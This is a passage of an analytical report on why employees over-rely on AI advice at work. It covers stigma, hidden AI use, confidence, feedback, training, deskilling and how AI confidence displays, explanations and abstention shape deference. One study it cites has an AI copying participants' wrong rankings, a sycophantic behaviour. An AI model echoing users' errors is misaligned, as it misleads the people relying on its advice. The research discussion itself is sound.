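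The Upwork experiment shows that fear of being judged can directly reduce reliance on AI, so the delayed effects that HFS describes would have to outweigh this reduction. The experiment does not refute HFS's chain as a whole, because it lasted half an hour, while HFS describes something that would take months, and the workers had no colleagues and no choice about using the tool.

### How people judge colleagues who use AI

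Workers have some reason to expect others to think less of them for using AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with more than 4,400 online participants in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first experiment, 497 people imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to disclose which tool they had used.

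Another 1,215 people then read short descriptions of employees and rated them. They rated employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had help from another source or no help. This was true whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

In the hiring experiment, 1,718 people played managers. Their pay depended on how well the person they chose performed, which gave them a reason to judge carefully. Some candidates used AI every day and others never did. Managers who did not use AI themselves tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer the daily users.

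In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty also depended on the task. It disappeared when the work was digital and suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. Participants even considered AI users slightly better suited to that work.

Almog's *λ* is positive with some managers and negative with others. An officer whose manager never uses AI has a reason to reject its advice, or at least to appear to. If her manager uses AI all day, she may look better by following it. Many employees probably have a manager of this second kind, since about a third of the executives and managers in Charter's survey said they trusted AI more than their own judgment.

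Professionals penalise AI use even when they can inspect the work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to review identical code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, although Reif and colleagues had found no difference by age or gender. In Almog's study, female freelancers did not cut their reliance on AI more than men did, but the HR specialist saw only anonymous profiles, so the women had no reason to expect harsher judgement.

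These studies measured what people think of AI users, but none measured whether employees responded by rejecting advice. Reif also notes that the evaluators were strangers forming a first impression, and that a long reputation for hard work might protect someone. The stigma may also weaken over time. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that colleagues learn less about a person from their AI use as the tools become standard. Almog's experiment took place in July 2025, and the same freelancers might worry less about being judged today.

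### Hiding reliance instead of reducing it

Unlike Almog's workers, many employees can hide their reliance on AI. In a 2025 WalkMe survey of more than 1,000 US workers, reported by Fortune (2025), 48.8% admitted to hiding their use of AI to avoid judgment. The share was slightly higher among top executives, at 53.4%. The people who hid their use were still using AI, so fear of judgment had done more to conceal their use than to change it.

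Employees can also benefit from hiding their use of AI. *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (Mealha, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Europe and the Americas, most of whom believed that AI gave them a better professional reputation than they deserved. Employees can be penalised for using AI but credited for the work it produces, so their best strategy may be to use it without telling anyone.

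Hidden AI use matters for over-reliance because colleagues can't check AI advice they don't know about. A credit officer who pastes an AI's analysis into her own memo gives her manager no reason to look for the errors that AI tends to make. The manager may also trust the memo more because he thinks an experienced officer wrote it.

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that, in the KPMG and Melbourne study, 66% of employees had used AI output without evaluating it and over half had avoided revealing that they used AI. If both figures cover the same employees, at least 16% had done both at some point. The figures can't show that hiding AI use led employees to check its output less.

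Workers seem to be hiding less about their use and knowledge of AI. According to Allwork.Space (2026), the share who told WalkMe that they had passed off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026, and the share who had pretended to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% to 28.3%. If they are hiding less because they are less afraid of being judged, managers may see more reliance on AI, which could alarm executives, even if employees are not relying on it more in their decisions.

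### Fear of a failed experiment

The first link in HFS's chain, that fear keeps employees from experimenting, has some support. *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm about psychological safety, the belief that one can ask questions, admit mistakes and try things at work without being punished. Employees rated statements such as "I won't receive criticism if I admit to an error or mistake", and 55.7% said they used AI tools in their regular work.

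Each extra point of psychological safety was associated with 30% higher odds of using AI. For an average employee, that would mean a rise in the probability of using AI from about 56% to 62%. Most employees gave similar scores, so a full point is a large difference. A more typical difference of 0.61 points (one standard deviation) corresponds to a rise of less than four percentage points. Fear of criticism may keep some people from trying AI, but it can explain only a small part of why 44% of employees at this firm did not use it.

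Among employees who used AI, those who felt safer did not use it noticeably more often and had not been using it for longer. If fear kept people from practising, one might expect fearful users to use AI less often. Reich and colleagues suggest that once people have adopted a tool, its usefulness and their habits matter more than how safe they feel. But frequency is a crude measure of experimenting, because an employee can use the same prompt ten times a day without ever testing where the AI fails.

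The survey collected data at only one point in time, so it can't show that safety caused people to adopt AI. Supportive teams may also have better tools or more helpful managers. Reich and colleagues did not measure how employees responded to wrong advice, so their results can't show whether fear leads employees to defer to AI. If anything, the immediate effect of fear in their data is to keep people from using AI at all.

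Some leaders share this fear. beSpacific's *Creating psychological safety in the AI era* summarises a survey of 500 business leaders by MIT Technology Review Insights. It found that 22% had hesitated to lead an AI project because they might be blamed if it went wrong, while 73% felt safe giving honest feedback at work. HFS reported a much higher figure for employees, 72%, but the two surveys asked different questions. Leaders may have less to fear, but it's also easier to agree that other people are afraid than to admit to having held back.

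The same survey found that 83% of leaders believe a culture of psychological safety measurably improves AI projects. Their opinion about project success does not show whether such a culture makes employees better at rejecting bad advice. Staff who feel safe may question the AI more often, but they may also adopt it faster and use it for more decisions, giving them more opportunities to over-rely on it.

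Fear of failure could produce deference more directly if employees see overruling the AI as the experiment that might fail. Suppose the credit officer rejects a loan the AI recommended approving, and the firm then borrows from a rival bank and does well. The mistake is hers alone, whereas she could have shared the blame with the software if she had approved a bad loan on its advice. She might therefore defer even if she had years of practice and thought the AI was wrong. HFS's chain leaves out this possibility, and encouraging her to experiment with new tools would not address it.

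Fear of failure could also lead employees to defer to AI through a lack of practice, but only if that lack of practice weakens their judgment and confidence.

### Fear of admitting ignorance

Employees who ask a colleague for help have to admit ignorance to someone whose opinion matters. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of research on AI in leadership roles reports that people often speak more honestly to AI leaders than to human managers, partly because it feels less socially risky. For the same reason, employees could take embarrassing questions to a chatbot instead of asking a colleague or pretending to know.

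A Use.ai survey, which Canadian HR Reporter covered in November 2026, suggests that AI is making it harder for workers to admit ignorance. Of the 10,417 workers surveyed in North America, Europe, Australia and Latin America, 56% said AI made it feel riskier to admit not knowing something at work, and 49% said managers and colleagues expected them to ask AI first. Forty-three percent had asked AI before going to a manager or colleague, and 37% had pretended to know something in the past six months.

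Before AI, a new credit officer could ask what a covenant was (a condition attached to a loan) and expect a patient answer. Now a colleague may wonder why she didn't look it up in ten seconds. Expecting her to ask AI first is reasonable for definitions, which AI handles well, but less reasonable for questions such as why the bank stopped lending to a certain builder, because the AI may not have the answer and may give a plausible one anyway.

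These totals have the same weakness as HFS's. Since 56% and 43% add up to less than 100%, there may be nobody who both found ignorance riskier and had asked AI first. Employees may also ask AI because their manager expects it or because it is quick. In figures published by the consultancy Innovative Human Capital on why workers ask AI instead of a manager, 52.4% said that AI responds faster and 38.2% said that they wanted to avoid tension or judgment. The origin of those figures is unclear, so they are weak evidence, but speed probably matters at least as much as fear.

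An employee can ask an AI first without deferring to it. The danger is that people do this mainly on subjects they know little about, where they are least able to notice a wrong answer. In the survey that Mealha reported, 64% of employees had used AI for work they could not have done alone. The work may have been good, but they could not easily have checked it. A colleague could have checked it, and managers in the Nvidia forecasting experiment became more accurate after talking to their peers. Employees who avoid asking a colleague to spare themselves embarrassment lose that second opinion.

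Gill similarly says that experienced staff can see where an AI is missing something or misleading them, but someone writing a kind of report for the first time may not. In the Use.ai survey, 71% of workers aged 18 to 29 said that admitting uncertainty felt riskier, compared with 44% of those aged 45 and older. The workers with the strongest reason to ask an AI privately are therefore often the least prepared to catch its mistakes.

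In Charter's survey, junior staff were only half as likely as executives to say that they trusted AI over their own judgment. If fear of being judged were the main cause of deference, junior staff should defer the most. Some of them may use answers they don't particularly trust because they have no other source of help, but fear of admitting ignorance can hardly explain why executives trust AI so much.

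Some employees also fear that resisting AI will make them look bad. HR Dive describes a survey of more than 1,000 US professionals in which some said they pretended to use AI rather than push back against it. Some workers in WalkMe's survey did the opposite and hid their AI use.

A young officer can have more than one of these fears at once. She may ask the AI about an unfamiliar kind of loan to avoid looking ignorant, then present its answer as her own to avoid looking dependent. If the answer is wrong, her manager sees neither the question nor the AI's part in the mistake. Her manager could help by asking colleagues questions in front of her, and by treating "I asked the AI and I'm not sure it's right" as a normal thing to say. Telling her that it is safe to experiment with AI would not address either fear.

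## Do practice and confidence help employees reject wrong AI answers?

Practice helps people reject wrong AI answers mainly when they find out afterwards whether they or the AI was right. Without that feedback, people learn little from hours of using an AI tool, and there is limited evidence that courses on AI protect them. People who are confident in their own ability tend to check AI output more closely, but this prevents mistakes only when they really have that ability. These findings only partly support HFS Research's claim that too little experimenting with AI leads to poor judgment and low confidence, and then to deference.

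### Practice in the work itself

HFS's chain concerns practice with AI, but there is better evidence that practice in the work itself helps employees reject wrong AI answers. For a credit officer, practice in the work means assessing loans herself until she knows what a failing firm's accounts look like, rather than spending the same months working with an AI's recommendations.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

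| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms where the AI was wrong. When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that checked its staff only while the AI was working well would hardly notice the difference between experts and beginners. The percentages probably don't carry over to a clinic, because the AI in the study was wrong far more often than a real product would be and no patient depended on the ratings.

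Other studies also suggest that wrong AI answers mislead people with more experience or training less often. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, while online crowdworkers did so 75.5% of the time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written cases and found that the odds of the AI biasing a decision were 91% lower at the higher level of training. With only 20 residents, the true effect could be much smaller.

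Experience can also make people reject good advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Some of what looks like expert judgment may therefore be a general reluctance to take advice. But this reluctance can't fully explain the mammogram results, because the most experienced radiologists did at least as well as the others when the suggestions were right.

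### Why outcomes matter more than hours

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what people learn from using an AI repeatedly. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each before giving a final answer to each. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Some participants saw the correct answer after each discussion and others never did. The table shows how often the chatbot persuaded people.

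| | Chatbot with a perfect record | Chatbot that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Participants who never saw the answers spent just as long with the chatbot but didn't learn whether to trust it. The ten-point gap in the bottom row could be due to chance. Trust tended to be high from the start rather than growing with use, and it fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Shaw and Nave found that people rejected more wrong answers when they received both a bonus and feedback. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback can make a large difference without a bonus.

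Using an AI does little by itself to teach employees when to reject its answers. Suppose the credit officer, working alone, is right about 850 of 1,000 loans, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they will disagree on 185 loans and the AI will be right about roughly three-quarters of those, so she should usually defer to it. If the AI is right 75% of the time, they will disagree on 325 loans and she will be right about roughly two-thirds of those, so she should usually overrule it. But unless she learns which firms repaid, she sees only that the AI often contradicts her, and she still wouldn't know who was right after another thousand loans.

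Most experiments on people working with AI gave them no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the studies behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback. Berger and colleagues counted 74 studies, only 10 of which told participants whether their answers were right.

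When participants received no feedback, people working with AI scored 0.17 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When they received feedback, they scored 0.12 above. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with scores 0.31 below without feedback and 0.30 above with it. Feedback may help people learn which explanations tend to go with wrong answers, which would make the explanations more useful. The estimates are imprecise, and none of the 74 studies compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies may account for part of the gap.

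Feedback on past answers doesn't necessarily help people spot the next wrong one. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 24 participants had a chatbot that was right on four questions and then argued for a wrong answer to the fifth. Their confidence moved towards that answer by about 46 points on average, about the same as for all participants whose chatbot had a perfect record. They had felt least sure about the fifth question, which would have made them easier to persuade. A loan officer who learns only that her AI is right 95% of the time has good reason to trust it, but she also needs to know which kinds of loan it gets wrong.

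Feedback at work is often slow, and Wolczynski and colleagues note that doctors often never learn how their diagnoses turned out. A bank could avoid the wait by having loan officers try the AI on old loans with known outcomes. HFS's chain is most convincing here, because fear of being judged could discourage an officer from taking part in such a trial. But an officer who uses the AI every day on new loans does not get the same feedback.

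### Courses in AI literacy

Many employers hope to teach judgment about AI through courses in AI literacy, which cover what AI can do, how to use it and how to check its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

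Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss on the cases with wrong advice was about 28 points. Twenty hours of training didn't fully protect these doctors from wrong advice. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors, who might have done worse.

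Training seems to have some effect on how people use AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a workshop improved how students managed their use of an AI in a science task. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank options in a survival exercise, first alone and then with an AI. The participants did two rounds of the exercise, with training in prompting in between. After the training, the AI copied participants' wrong rankings less often, so its advice improved, but errors still spread between the participants and the AI.

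Students' ratings of their own AI skills hardly changed after the workshop and didn't predict how they used the AI or how well they did the task. A company that judges its AI course by asking staff how much they learned could therefore miss an improvement or report one that never happened.

The same weakness affects a widely quoted finding that people who know more about AI are worse at judging their own work with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone solved 13.65. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more.

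That relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.21, so technical knowledge accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and people who overrate their knowledge may overrate their scores too. The study's measures of critical appraisal and practical use of AI were not reliably related to overestimation. These results are a good reason not to assume that self-declared AI experts judge their own work well, but they don't show that learning about AI makes people's judgment worse.

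In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues added a group without AI and promised participants a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores. On average, the AI users solved 13.3 problems and estimated 17.1, while the others solved 9.7 and estimated 13.6. AI raised scores by 3.6 problems but left overestimation about the same, at nearly four problems in both groups. By contrast, in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants with and without AI did slightly better on a six-question test than they had expected.

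An employee is better able to catch wrong answers if she feels less sure when the AI is wrong. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants' confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, so it gave little warning of errors. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, so they had few chances to notice a problem.

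### The Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon survey

The last link in HFS's chain is that low confidence leads to deference. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They collected 936 examples of these workers using AI for tasks. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and rated, from one to five, their confidence that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI and that they could evaluate the output.

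Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. The odds of critical thinking were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI, 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in oneself, and 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output. Starting from 59%, the share of examples with critical thinking would fall to about 42% with one more point of confidence in the AI, or rise to about 65% with one more point of confidence in oneself.

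Participants' explanations partly support HFS. Some said they accepted the AI's output by default because they doubted their own ability, for example to write a legal letter. Lee and colleagues don't say how many gave this reason, but they report that 83 participants mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 thought the task was trivial and 44 lacked time.

A survey like this is good evidence of what people believe about their own work, including motives that an experimenter could not see. It can't show how often they over-relied on AI, because nobody checked whether the AI's answers were right. It also can't show that confidence changed how people thought. Someone who checks an AI's work and finds mistakes will lose confidence in it, so the checking may come before the change in confidence.

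People are also poor judges of how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easy tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. The knowledge workers were describing what they had already done, which is easier than predicting, but they may still have remembered being more careful than they were.

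### Trust in the AI against confidence in oneself

A simple rule helps explain how confidence affects deference. Let *t* be the officer's estimate of the chance that the AI is right about a loan, and *c* her estimate of the chance that she is right. If she only wants the right answer, she follows the AI when:

*t* > *c*

Almog's model of the Upwork freelancers had the same form, but he had told them how accurate the AI was, whereas most employees have to guess. Let *a* be the AI's actual accuracy on loans of this kind and *s* the officer's. Without further clues about a particular loan, she should follow the AI when *a* is greater than *s*. She makes the wrong choice only if she misjudges the AI, herself or both by enough to rank the two in the wrong order. An officer who thinks she is right 70% of the time but is actually right 85% of the time should still follow an AI that is right 95%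 of the time.

Now suppose the bank's AI is right on 80 of every 100 loans to seasonal businesses, and two officers both know this.

| | Confidence in own answers | Actual accuracy alone | What the officer does | Correct decisions per 100 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident expert | 70% | 90% | Follows the AI | 80 |
| Overconfident novice | 90% | 60% | Ignores the AI | 60 |

The expert would have made ten more correct decisions by relying on her own judgement. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, following it corrects eight of her errors but replaces 18 of her right answers with wrong ones. The novice would have made 20 more correct decisions by following the AI. By ignoring it, he avoids bad advice on 12 loans but rejects good advice on 32.

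Low confidence leads to over-reliance only in people who are better than they think. A programme that made staff more confident would therefore help the expert, but only if it raised her confidence above 80%. It would make no difference to the novice, and it could harm a third officer who is right 60% of the time, knows it and sensibly follows the AI. If the programme convinced him that he was right 85% of the time, he would start ignoring the AI and make 20 more mistakes per 100 loans.

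Experiments broadly support this account. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that people whose confidence matched their accuracy relied on an AI more appropriately. It proposed adjusting people's confidence to fit their accuracy, which would mean making some people less confident. Martin's reanalysis of the radiologists' data had a similar result.

Jones and colleagues found that the chatbot was more persuasive when it argued for right answers than for wrong ones, but only among people who started out very confident in their own answer. Less confident people were about as easy to talk into a wrong answer as a right one. This fits the idea that unsure people defer without telling good advice from bad. But the researchers didn't change anyone's confidence, so the confident participants may have known more.

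Trust in the AI and self-confidence are also hard to separate. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence that the AI displayed. This could help an overconfident novice if the AI displayed suitably low confidence, but it could also make an expert who is right 90% of the time less confident than she should be if she works with an AI that displays 70% confidence.

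### Losing the skill

Deference may also cause a loss of skill, whereas in HFS's chain the loss of skill comes first. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured doctors' unassisted performance after they had worked with AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

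A fall of six percentage points is large, but the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so patients who had colonoscopies without it before it was introduced may have differed from those who did afterwards. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and notes that it doesn't show whether any loss of skill lasts.

The endoscopists may have formed a habit of waiting for the AI to show them where to look, rather than lost skill. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that an AI had missed, the readers typically caught 71% when they worked without it, but only 39% when they could see its prompts. Nobody loses a skill in one session, so they were probably paying less attention to places the AI hadn't marked. A habit like this might be easier to reverse than a loss of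 knowledge.

Even if the loss of skill is real, it has to be weighed against what the AI adds. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, a similar AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients may therefore be better off overall while the AI is running, but worse off when it is unavailable or misses something.

The evidence for office work is weaker. GoTo's survey recorded workers' worries about their skills but did not test those skills, and Ni and colleagues attribute the decline among Alibaba's top agents to disrupted routines.

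If a loan officer loses skill, how much she then relies on the AI depends on whether she notices. If her confidence falls too, she will follow the AI more, which may be the right choice, though she will catch fewer of its errors. If her confidence stays the same, she becomes more like the overconfident novice. In either case, assessing some loans without the AI might restore her skill.

### Confident people who defer

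Senior people are usually confident, yet in Charter's survey executives and managers were about twice as likely as junior staff to say they trusted AI more than their own judgment. Low confidence therefore can't be the only cause of deference. For example, an executive who is 85% sure of her own answer and 95% sure of the AI's will follow the AI, while a junior employee who is 60% sure of his own answer and 50% sure of the AI's will not. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, confidence in the AI had a much stronger association with critical thinking than self-confidence did.

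Charter's result doesn't rule out a role for low confidence, because confidence varies by subject and Charter didn't ask about particular tasks. An executive who is sure of her strategy may be unsure about tax law. Lee and colleagues found that critical thinking was related to people's confidence in the AI for a specific task, but not to their general trust in AI.

Executives may also get less feedback on the AI's answers. A leader who hands her team a plan she made with ChatGPT may never hear which parts they had to fix, so she has no reason to trust ChatGPT less. A programme to build junior employees' confidence would not change this. Telling leaders what their teams had to correct would at least give them the kind of evidence that made participants in the chatbot experiments more sceptical.

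## How does the AI's own behaviour encourage or discourage deference?

An AI that gives a confident answer to every question encourages people to defer to it, whether or not it is right. People also check a more accurate AI less, but usually not so much less that they lose the benefit of its better advice. An AI can discourage deference by showing evidence instead of a verdict, stating its uncertainty or sometimes withholding advice, but each of these has worked only for some people or some kinds of case.

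### Better advice, less effort

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each screened 44 applications for a software engineering job. Dell'Acqua asked them to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, which he knew because he had built the applications from an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew its accuracy. After 12 practice applications, each recruiter assessed 32 without feedback, for a bonus of up to $20.

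Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent longer on each application than those whose AI was 85% accurate, and followed its recommendations less often. Dell'Acqua concluded that people "fall asleep at the wheel" when an AI is very good, and that companies may sometimes get better decisions from a worse system.

His evidence that people made less effort is stronger than his evidence that they decided worse. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) puts recruiters' accuracy at 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the 75%-accurate AI and 74.4% with the 85%-accurate AI. The one-point gap between the last two could easily be due to chance. The group with the weaker AI did significantly better only on a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision. Collins also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that it had performed "very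 well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that it had performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have affected recruiters as much as the accuracy did.

Collins's main objection is that the AI that was 85% accurate would have done better without the recruiters, who scored 74.4% with its help. They must have rejected at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they also corrected some of its errors. Although they made less effort with the better AI, they still relied on it too little.

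Dell'Acqua's mathematical model explains why recruiters put in less effort when the AI is more precise. Checking a candidate takes an amount of effort, *C*, and the recruiter checks only if the AI's signal leaves the chance that the candidate is good between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in that range. But the model assumes that checking always finds the right answer, which implies that decisions would be perfect with a useless AI because the recruiter would check everyone. Real recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so a company loses less from reduced checking than the model implies.

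Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, and found that the loss of effort was too small to outweigh the value of the advice. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true.

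| Who decided, and what they saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of only three probability levels | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI where it was confident; people elsewhere, without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI where it was confident; people elsewhere, with its probability | 74.9% |

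Participants who saw the AI's probability used outside sources for fewer statements than those who did not (63% compared with about 69%) and spent less time on each (about 45 seconds compared with 48), but they were more accurate. The best arrangement had the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, this arrangement would send far fewer statements to people and barely improve on the AI alone.

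Fact-checking for small bonuses differs from reviewing loans, where the officer may have information that the AI lacks. But the experiment gives companies little reason to choose a worse AI to keep staff alert, and dividing up the cases helps more.

### The rising price of vigilance

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that when a company pays people only for accuracy, the cost of getting them to put any effort into checking an AI grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

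A simplified version uses the earlier symbols, with *a* for the AI's accuracy and *h* for the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose checking costs her effort worth *k*, and she never spoils a right answer. Checking raises her chance of a correct decision by (1 − *a*)*h*, so a bonus *B* for each correct decision is enough only if:

*B* ≥ *k* / ((1 − *a*)*h*)

If checking a file takes effort that the credit officer values at $10 and catches half of the errors, she needs a bonus of $100 per correct decision to make checking worthwhile when the AI is right 80% of the time. At 95% she needs $400, and at 99% she needs $2,000. If the bonus is smaller, skipping the check is a reasonable choice rather than laziness, because she would almost always earn the bonus anyway.

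Effort also depends on what people believe about the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that whether a better model improves joint results depends partly on how far workers misjudge its abilities. Visible mistakes can correct an inflated opinion, but people will see fewer of them as models improve. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one person said that seeing an AI cite an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more.

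### Confidence and stated uncertainty

When an AI always gives an answer, people may stop admitting that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes research at three French and Italian universities. Access to AI advice cut participants' willingness to answer "I don't know" from 44% to 3%. Their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Participants were trusting wrong answers, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show what ordinary advice would do. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying for employers, because a credit officer who would once have asked a colleague about an unfamiliar loan may no longer notice that she needs to.

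An AI can make people more careful by stating its uncertainty. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" reduced over-reliance when people looked up information. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent more time on statements where the AI expressed uncertainty and less where it expressed confidence. Three levels of certainty worked as well as exact percentages, so a bank could use red, yellow and green labels with little loss.

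These benefits depend on the stated confidence being accurate. The researchers had corrected GPT-4o's probabilities against known answers, but a chatbot that writes "I'm fairly certain" in an office usually hasn't been corrected against that office's own cases. A green label on bad loans would draw the officer's attention away from them.

Participants also relied too little on the AI when it stated high confidence. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true above 69% or below 33%, they would have done better by following it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own information, because they gave the AI's probability about the right weight. Making the AI sound more certain would not correct that overconfidence, and would make its errors more persuasive.

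### Verdicts, explanations and evidence

Explanations can increase deference to an AI, even though seeing its reasons should help people find flaws in them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. Teams of people and AI were no more accurate with explanations than with just the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations usually argue for the AI's answer, and they can be persuasive even when that answer is wrong.

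Showing people only the evidence an AI had found led to less over-reliance than other kinds of help in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking study. People got this help on claims about which the AI was unsure. The evidence, shown with the AI's search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own judgment was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no detectable harm. The other kinds of help raised accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong, so they didn't improve accuracy overall.

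An AI can also offer alternatives instead of a single verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when its first choice was right. When its first choice was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, so seeing both answers did not reliably help people avoid the AI's mistakes.

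At the bank, an AI could show the officer the three late payments and the fall in sales it found without recommending "decline", leaving her to reach her own conclusion. But the AI would still have chosen what to show her, so a forged invoice it missed would be missing from the evidence. Withholding the recommendation protects her against a bad conclusion by the AI, but much less against the omission errors that Skitka's group found in their flight simulation.

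### When the AI withholds advice

Some systems decline to advise on certain cases, which researchers call abstention. Wolczynski and colleagues used a personal finance experiment to test how abstention affects people's willingness to accept the advice they do get. The 455 participants made eight decisions, giving an initial answer each time before seeing any advice. For one group, the AI advised every time. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, and participants had read that it advised only when its input would be useful. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often they switched to it.

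| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who rated themselves most expert (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes abstained from advising, mainly because abstention kept their interest from fading. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% when it sometimes abstained. The small decline among other participants could be due to chance.

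The researchers think abstention spared experts some of the tiring work of weighing advice, and experts did report about 20% less mental burden. But the researchers estimate that this relief accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in acceptance, so something else probably mattered too.

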